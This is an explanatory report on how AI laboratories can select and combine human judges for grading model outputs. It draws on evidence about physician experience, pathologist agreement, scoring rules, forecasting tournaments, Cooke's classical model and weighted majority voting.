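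| Performance with more years in practice | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no link on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No link | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no link on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

Physicians with more experience performed worse on at least some outcomes in 45 of the 62 evaluations, and consistently better in only one. The pattern was clearest for knowledge, where younger physicians or more recent graduates did better in all twelve studies. In one of these, physicians answered questions about heart attack treatments that randomised trials had already tested. Those under 40 were more likely to believe in the treatments that improve survival and less likely to believe in those the trials had discredited.

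There is less evidence about patients' health outcomes, which only seven studies measured. Choudhry and colleagues consider the strongest to be a study of 39,007 heart attack patients. In that study, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the treating physician graduated from medical school, after adjusting for the severity of the patients' illness and the physician's specialty. The standard error was 0.27 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

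A tally of this kind gives a small study as much weight as a large one. It also can't separate the effects of ageing from those of having trained in an earlier period. Some results went the other way. In one study, older physicians were more likely to test diabetic patients for protein in the urine. In another, physicians with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care. Sixteen years later, the review *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) still described the evidence in its abstract as conflicting.

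The findings on knowledge matter most for an AI laboratory, because grading a chatbot's medical answer depends heavily on knowing the current evidence. Physicians who trained at the same time may share the same outdated beliefs, so a panel of senior physicians could agree on a wrong grade. The studies mostly compared fully qualified doctors with one another, so they do not suggest hiring the least experienced people available. One credential did help, since specialists knew more than generalists in the heart attack survey.

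### Pathologists reading the same slides

Pathologists decide from a tissue sample whether a patient has cancer, and other physicians usually treat their diagnosis as the truth. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers tested how often 115 pathologists in eight US states agreed with leading specialists. Each read 60 slides of breast tissue, one per case, from a set of 240, and sorted them into four categories. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference labels by reading all 240 cases separately and then discussing the ones on which they differed.

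The 115 pathologists matched the reference on 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. Agreement depended strongly on the diagnosis:

| Reference diagnosis | Readings that matched |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Benign, without abnormal cells | 87% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it) | 48% |

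The researchers had deliberately included many cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ, so the overall figure would probably be higher for an ordinary mix of biopsies.

Credentials and experience made a smaller difference than the type of case. Pathologists whose main post was at an academic medical centre matched the reference 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Those who read at least 20 breast cases a week reached 80%, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Pathologists who had specialist training in breast pathology, or who said colleagues considered them experts in it, reached 79%, compared with 74% for the rest. That last difference fell just short of statistical significance.

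Weekly caseload is a more specific measure than years in practice because it counts how often someone performs the task in question, which is close to the kind of practice Kahneman and Klein have in mind. A laboratory could ask candidates something similar, such as how many patients with chest pain they see in a month.

All these percentages measure agreement with three eminent specialists whose own accuracy is unknown. The three independently gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases. Their individual first readings matched the final reference 90.3% of the time, but that figure is inflated because those readings helped determine the reference. In 17 of the 240 cases, the specialists had not all agreed at first and their final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. The participants' most common diagnosis may have been right in some of those cases. Academic pathologists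 may also have matched the reference more often partly because they learned to draw the boundaries between categories as the specialists did, which would raise their agreement even if those boundaries did not predict what happened to patients.

### Leniency and accuracy in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades, which seems to suggest that who does the grading hardly matters. When they removed the grades of seven physicians they had identified as outliers, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

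But the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in leniency, and two equally lenient physicians can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose two physicians grade the same 1,000 answers, of which 770 are acceptable. The first wrongly fails 25 good answers and wrongly passes 25 bad ones, while the second makes 150 of each error. Both pass 770 answers, so the identity of the physician explains none of the variation in their grades. Yet the first is right 95% of the time and the second 70%. HealthBench has no independent record of which answers were acceptable, so nobody can calculate the physicians' accuracy from its grades.

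Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of matching the physician's specialty to the case, but they acknowledge that their test was weak. The data do not list the physicians' specialties. Instead, a language model sorted the cases by subject, and the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the other cases that physician had graded. On average, the most common specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases, so many of the inferences may be wrong. The test also measured whether physicians disagreed less within their presumed specialty, not whether they were more accurate. Specialists could be more accurate than generalists and still disagree just as often, for instance because they notice different problems in a borderline answer.

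Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variation in errors arose at the level of the individual question. If doing well on one case does little to predict doing well on the next, any single ranking of physicians will be a poor guide to their performance on a particular case, whether it is based on titles, reputation or an overall test score.

### Credentials as an entry requirement

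Credentials look much more useful for comparing people inside a field with people outside it. The gap in accuracy can be large, as it was on GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard multiple-choice questions written by people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

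The non-experts were also highly educated, but in other fields. A doctorate alone was therefore not enough, and the advantage came from training in the subject of the question. Specialists in the heart attack survey likewise knew more than generalists.

The gap between experts and non-experts is larger on GPQA than it would be on ordinary questions, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that fellow experts answered correctly and non-experts got wrong. The writers also supplied the answer key, so other experts could have been marked right for sharing a mistake common in their field. Leading models have since outscored the experts, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest for measuring AI. But it is still good evidence that a capable person with a search engine can't quickly replace someone trained in the subject.

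Credentials therefore work better as an entry requirement than as a ranking. An AI laboratory that needs judges for answers about heart disease has good reason to require training in cardiology and to prefer people who still see heart patients regularly. It has much less reason to assume that a department head will grade more accurately than another practising cardiologist, or that thirty years of experience are better than ten. Nothing in these studies would justify siding with the more senior of two fully qualified reviewers when they disagree.

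In fields that rarely check their judgments against outcomes, even the credentials required for entry are doubtful evidence of skill. Goldman points to the mental health professions, where the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that extensive credentials concealed a lack of demonstrated skill. A degree in such a field shows that its holder has learned what the teachers believe, but those beliefs remain untested.

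A laboratory that wants to rank the candidates who meet its requirements has to test them, as researchers did when they scored virologists' forecasts of a laboratory trial. Experts may object to being tested less than their status would suggest. Only one of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers.

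## How is a track record measured, and how far does it carry over?

If candidate judges answer test questions with yes or no, a laboratory can count how many each gets right. But a judge who says an answer is 95% likely to be safe gives the laboratory more information than a judge who just says it is safe. Scoring probabilities requires a formula, and if the formula is badly chosen, judges get the best scores by misreporting what they think.

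### Scoring probabilities

The most widely used formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 75% scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

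Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Her expected score is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

A forecaster who is 70% sure of an event and reports probability r has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r². This is lowest at r = 0.7, so she expects to do best by reporting what she believes. If she reports 90% instead, her expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The same algebra works for any other probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The unsquared distance is not proper. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so a forecaster who is 70% sure would do best to claim certainty.

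The guarantee holds for people who want the best expected score. Someone who only wants to finish first among hundreds may do better by exaggerating, because bold forecasts make both very good and very bad total scores more likely.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose that one in a hundred runs of an AI agent involves sabotage. A judge who always puts the risk at 0.1% underestimates it tenfold, but their expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if they had always said 1%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened. Under that rule, the same mistake makes the expected score about 25% worse.

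### Calibration and telling cases apart

A good Brier score takes both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose two people forecast 100 events, of which 50 happen. Anna says 50% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Ben says 90% for half of the events and 10% for the other half. Of the events he puts at 90%, 40 out of 50 happen, and of those he puts at 10%, 10 out of 50 happen. He is overconfident, but he scores 0.17:

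0.25 + (0.9 − 0.8)² − (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17

The 0.25 is the score of someone who knows only that half of the events will happen. Ben's overconfidence worsens his score by 0.01, and his ability to tell the events apart improves it by 0.09. A laboratory could correct his overconfidence by reading his 90% as 80% and his 10% as 20%. No such correction would improve Anna's forecasts, because they are the same for every event.

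*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) found that most of the 515 tournament forecasters it studied were fairly well calibrated. The best ones stood out mainly because they were better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. This ability, measured on one set of questions, had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy on another set, compared with 0.36 for calibration.

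### How many questions it takes

Suppose one judge grades 80% of items correctly and another 85%. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of questions each judge must answer is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two error rates. The term after them measures how much luck affects each answer. If each judge answers only 100 questions, the worse judge scores higher about 15% of the time.

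Few laboratories have 900 medical answers whose quality they know for certain. Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. About 60 each are enough to tell a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time. Giving both judges the same questions also reduces the number needed, because they tend to find the same ones hard. If only the better judge is right on 10% of the questions and only the worse judge on 5%, about 470 shared questions are enough.

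Luck matters even more when a laboratory picks the top scorers from a large crowd. Suppose that 1,000 people, each of them right 80% of the time, take a 50-question test. About 18 of them will get at least 46 right, a score of 92%, by luck alone. If the laboratory hires them as judges, their next scores will fall to about 80%. To find out whether top scorers are skilled, the laboratory has to test them on new questions.

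### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran this check on a large scale in the Good Judgment Project. Their group was one of five in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three-month period.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first two years, in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. Its version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its values for yes-or-no questions are twice those given above. Someone who gave all outcomes equal probability would have scored 0.53, and the average volunteer scored 0.30.

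The volunteers chose which questions to answer, so a person could look skilled by picking easy ones. To prevent this, Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores by measuring how many standard deviations each person was above or below each question's average. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart.

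At that early stage each forecaster had tried only about 15 questions, which is far too few to rank two similar people but enough to distinguish the averages of two large groups from opposite ends of the scale. The analysis also excluded anyone who dropped out before the second year or made fewer than 30 predictions, and some of those people may have had less stable scores.

Each year the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next year. If their success had been luck, they would have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes figures from Tetlock's book on the project showing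 that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, and that the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters.

The elite teams probably account for some of this stability. When the project randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work in teams or alone, those in teams were more accurate. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* therefore describes its subjects as partly discovered and partly created. A superforecaster hired by a laboratory to work alone may be less accurate than their tournament record would suggest.

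Atanasov and Himmelstein split each person's questions at random into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on the two halves. Leaderboard ranks were less stable over time, with correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next. Leaderboard scores used the group's median for any question a person skipped, which may have obscured real differences between people. In the project's prediction markets, where performance was measured by earnings instead of Brier scores, the correlations were even lower, at 0.25 and 0.18.

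If scores in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.45, a person who finishes two standard deviations above the average one year will, on average, finish about 0.9 standard deviations above it the next. Of two forecasters picked at random, the one with the better record has about a 65% chance of doing better again. That is only a little better than using colleagues' ratings, which would identify the better forecaster 60% of the time if their true correlation with error were −0.30, a generous reading of Burgman's workshops. But next year's scores contain luck too, so a good record is a better guide to skill than the 65% suggests. A laboratory also gains more if it selects several people rather than one. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite crowds in the same kind of tournament outperformed larger, less selective ones.

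### Shortcuts to a track record

A tournament takes months, so researchers have looked for faster measures to identify skilled forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of these measures using the same 515 forecasters, all of whom had worked alone. If a measure depended on a person's forecasts, they calculated it from half of that person's questions and compared it with the person's accuracy on the other half.

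| What they measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Holding an advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

Earlier accuracy was the best predictor of later accuracy. The result for degrees fits the weak link between qualifications and accuracy in Burgman's workshops. But the project admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, so it can't show whether education matters in the wider population. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite a study of clinical trials in which physicians who worked on a trial predicted its result slightly less accurately than independent observers, although the difference was not significant.

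Tetlock found that political experts who thought like foxes were better calibrated than those who thought like hedgehogs, but in the tournament, volunteers who described themselves as foxes were not significantly more accurate than the rest. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that self-descriptions become less informative once people know which answer makes them look good.

Some of these measures won't help a laboratory choose graders. If a physician grades each answer only once, there are no updates to measure. The laboratory can measure closeness to the crowd, but this counts against a judge who is right when most others are wrong. In the earlier example of the dangerous dose, it would rank the one physician who had read the new trial below all those who had missed it.

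Researchers have also tried to identify good forecasters in a single sitting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. It combines forecasting questions with puzzles that check, for instance, whether people account for base rates and revise probabilities correctly given new evidence. An earlier version included puzzles that checked whether people wrongly treat 9 in 100 as a bigger chance than 1 in 10. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters.

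Explaining 75% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, which is higher than the correlation of 0.74 between two halves of the same person's tournament record. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The test's developers may have removed some of the luck from their measure of accuracy, or tested people who differed more in ability.

The test also misses some of the people it is meant to find. A laboratory that hired only from the top quarter of scorers would turn away a third of superforecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a superforecaster's account of the earlier version, notes that that version was better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best, and that results take a month or more because the forecasting questions must resolve first.

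### Seed questions in labelling work

People who label data for AI systems mostly judge things that already exist, so a laboratory can test the labellers without waiting to see what happens. It mixes seed questions, whose answers it already knows, into the ordinary work and doesn't tell the labellers which ones are the test. Because the labellers can't save their effort for those questions, their scores reflect how they normally work.

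Suppose a laboratory hides 20 seed questions in each person's first batch and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 14 right. A labeller who is right 85% of the time will fail about one time in 50, while one who is right 60% of the time will pass one time in four. A check of this length removes people who are guessing or not reading, but it is a poor way to tell which of the people who pass is best.

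The seed questions also have to resemble the rest of the work. Laboratories can most readily establish answers to easy questions, but a labeller who does well on those may do badly on the hard ones, where the laboratory needs a judge. Wrong seed answers do more harm than unrepresentative questions. If the answers came from an outdated textbook, the laboratory will dismiss labellers who know the newer evidence and keep those who repeat the textbook's mistakes.

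### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology and the research institute Resources for the Future, developed the best-known method for turning answers to seed questions into weights. He called it the classical model. Scientists used it to assess the danger from a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during an eruption that went on for years. It deals with numerical questions and works as follows:

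1. The analyst collects seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. The three numbers mark off four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them. The analyst counts how many actually did and calculates the probability that a calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck. This probability is the expert's statistical accuracy.
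4. The analyst also measures how informative the expert is, which mostly means how narrow the ranges are.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight at all.
6. For the questions of real interest, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the two measures in full, and Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, describe how the weights combine them. In this invented example, three experts have answered 20 seed questions:

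| Expert | True values in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 47% |
| B | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.91 | 53% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.00035 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them, when only a tenth should have. Expert B was somewhat overconfident but gave much narrower ranges than A and gets slightly more weight.

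The analyst then asks how many out of 1,000 untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. Expert A gives a 30% chance that the number is above 100, B gives 10% and C gives 1%. C has zero weight, so the weighted average is 0.47 × 30% + 0.53 × 10%, or about 19%. With equal weights it would be about 14%, because C's confident answer would count as much as the others.

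Overconfidence as bad as C's is common among real experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 professional studies. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, so an expert who was lucky on those questions got extra weight that the same lucky answers then seemed to justify.

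A fair test of the weights requires questions that were not used to set them. Researchers can seldom use the questions of real interest, because analysts consult experts when data are missing, and the answers rarely become known. They therefore split the seed questions, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them. Cooke (2013) discusses several such attempts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*.

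The way researchers split the questions can affect the result. If they leave out one question at a time, an expert who was badly wrong on the missing question gains weight just when the panel has to answer it, which makes the weights look worse than they are. Leaving out half of the questions may leave too few to measure anyone properly. The results still favour Cooke's method overall. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents comparisons for 62 studies, averaged over many splits, in which performance weights did better. It appeared in Resources, the magazine of Cooke's own institute, and he and his collaborators produced much of the other evidence.

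*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* is on the sceptical side of the dispute over weighting experts by their performance. A simple calculation shows why someone might doubt the weights. Suppose two experts make independent errors that average zero, with a variance of 1 for the better expert and 2 for the worse one. Weighting them equally gives a combined estimate with an error variance of 0.75. The best possible weights, two-thirds and one-third, reduce it to 0.67. If the analyst reverses those weights because the seed questions ranked the experts wrongly, the variance rises to 1.00. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the analyst has to be fairly sure who is better before weighting one expert above the other.

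However, besides adjusting weights between similar experts, Cooke's method removes people like Expert C, who are much easier to identify. It also asks experts for ranges, which help even without performance weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of producing a single best estimate, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved the results by 46% over combining their middle estimates with equal weights. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. About 70% of the gain therefore came from using the ranges, which a laboratory can do without ranking its experts.

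### From world events to AI

Most superforecasters earned their records on questions about elections, conflicts and economies that resolved within about a year. AI laboratories need judgments about what models can do and how dangerous they are, which changes much faster. Several studies have compared superforecasters with domain experts on such questions.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters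 and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

The overall tie hides differences between subjects. Four questions concerned AI progress, and these are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
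|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these give the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Always saying 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. But the superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the superforecasters by less.

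In both subjects the superforecasters expected less change. Expecting little change is sensible in world politics, where most things stay the same from one year to the next. It helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI. The four AI results amount to little more than one piece of evidence about who understands AI better, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress was likely to get all four wrong.

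The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risks to trust. But participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100, so picking out the more accurate forecasters does not settle the disagreement. Nobody knows yet whether those forecasters' long-run forecasts are also better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call tournaments a poor fit for such questions because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and good short-run stand-ins are hard to find.

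A trial of laboratory skills in 2025 gave the superforecasters a better result. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many in each group would complete all three:

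| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Because they know the subject well, the virologists may have found it hard to imagine how difficult the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was the gap between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the novices who had AI models. A gap that large would turn up by chance about 6.5% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. The comparison also rests on a single trial, whose disappointing results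 favoured anyone who tends to expect little change.

Neither experts nor top forecasters did well at predicting AI performance on a virology test. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. One question was when an AI model would match a leading team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

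The mistake mattered because participants also estimated how such a model would change the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the virologists. Anyone who used the lower figure because they thought such a model was years away was using a fifth of the median expert's estimate for a model that capable.

Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed in these surveys, the experts tended to expect more progress.

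A laboratory can deal with some of this by taking its seed questions from the work it needs done. To choose judges of a model's virology answers, it can test candidates on recent virology answers whose quality it has established. It can then write new seed questions when a new model starts making different mistakes. The same applies if the candidates are AI systems, which had nearly caught up with professional forecasters in Metaculus tournaments by spring 2026. When the question is what a model can already do, as it was with the virology test, testing the model is more reliable than asking even the best forecaster.

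## How many judges are needed, and how should their judgments be combined?

Even a judge with an excellent track record gets some items wrong. A laboratory can catch some of these mistakes by having several judges assess each item and combining their answers. The benefit depends on how many judges there are and how accurate each is, but most of all on whether they make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

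Suppose three judges each grade yes-or-no items correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The total is 0.896, so three judges who are each wrong one time in five produce a majority that is wrong about one time in ten. The same calculation for other panels gives:

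| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described this effect, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022) stress in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* how easily it reverses. If every judge is a little better than a coin toss, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, but if every judge is a little worse, it approaches zero. Panels of weak judges also need to be large. If each judge is right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

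Judges can average 80% accuracy even if most of them get certain items wrong. Suppose that three-quarters of the items are easy, and each judge gets 95% of them right. The rest are misleading, and each judge gets only 35% of those right. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three judges is right on 81.5% of all items, a vote of five on 80.8%, and a vote of nine on 79.3%, which is slightly worse than one judge alone. A very large panel would get every easy item right and every misleading item wrong, scoring 75%.

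### Shared errors and the effective number of judges

Judges who are misled by the same things make correlated errors. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if a mistake by one judge does not change the probability of a mistake by another, and 1 if they always err on the same items. Two judges who are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent, and on 8.8% if ρ were 0.3.

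Statisticians can express the cost of this overlap as a loss of judges. With n independent judges, the share who are wrong on an item has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for a single judge. If every pair of judges has error correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

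Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6 independent ones. Three count as 1.9 and five as 2.3, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ, or 3.3. If a laboratory with nine judges hired nine more, the effective number would rise only to 3.0. If it could instead reduce the correlation to 0.1, for instance by choosing physicians who trained in different places and decades, nine judges would count as 5.

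The effective number of judges measures how much independent evidence the votes contain. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In the example with the traps, the correlation is 0.42 and nine judges count as about 2.1, yet their majority vote is less accurate than a single judge.

### Giving better judges more weight

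A majority can also do worse than a single judge when judges differ in ability. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five independent judges whose accuracies are 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Their majority is right 82% of the time, so asking only the best judge would be more accurate.

If the laboratory knows each judge's accuracy, p, it can use a weighted vote. For independent judges, the best possible weight is log(p / (1 − p)):

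| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) sets out the proof, which uses the same arithmetic as Goldman's calculation about expert endorsements. Each independent vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge is right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge's weight is log(p / (1 − p)). A judge who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the vote counts for the opposite answer.

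In the five-judge example, the four weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.06, so they can't outvote the best judge, who has a weight of 2.20. The weighted vote therefore always matches the best judge's and is right 90% of the time. If another judge with 70% accuracy joined, the five weaker judges would have a combined weight of 2.91 and could outvote the best judge, but only if all five agreed.

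The weights also show when it helps to ask for two more opinions. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 1.69, the same as one judge who is right 84% of the time. If they join a third judge who is right less than 84% of the time, a simple majority of the three will be more accurate than the third judge alone. If the third judge is right more often than that, the majority will be less accurate.

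All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and that each judge is equally accurate on every item and for both answers. If judges share errors, the weights can make the panel less accurate than its best judge. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, and two others, who trained together and always give the same answer, are right 80% of the time. The pair's two votes contain no more evidence than one, but their combined weight of 2.77 is enough to outvote the better judge on every disagreement, so the panel is right only 80% of the time.

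The laboratory also has to estimate each judge's accuracy, usually from seed questions, as Cooke does for experts who give numerical ranges. A judge who got all 20 seed questions right would get infinite weight. Li's version avoids this by adding one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record, which gives that judge a weight of log(21 / 1) = 3.0.

Rough estimates of the judges' accuracy are often good enough. Abramowitz and colleagues imagine a chair who weights the five judges by how likely each is to agree with the chair. If the chair is right only 60% of the time, all the weights come out far too small, but they are in the right order and roughly the right proportions. The weighted vote is therefore right 89.8% of the time, almost as often as with perfect weights.

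### Estimating accuracy from disagreements

A laboratory without seed questions can try to estimate the judges' accuracy from the pattern of their disagreements. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. As an invented example, take three judges who have each graded the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| Votes | Answers | Chance that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
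|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 12 | 66% | 40% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 30 | 95% | 96% |

The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the judges:

1. Treat the majority answer as correct. A differs from it on 12 answers, B on 14 and C on 30, so their estimated accuracies are 88%, 86% and 70%.
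2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely the majority is to be right in each row. Where A disagrees with B and C, the odds in favour of the majority are (0.86 / 0.14) × (0.70 / 0.30) ÷ (0.88 / 0.12) = 1.95, which is a probability of 66%.
3. Recalculate each judge's accuracy with these probabilities. A now gets 34% of a point for each of the 12 answers on which A stood alone, instead of nothing. The new accuracies are 86%, 84% and 63%.
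4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. They settle at 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C.

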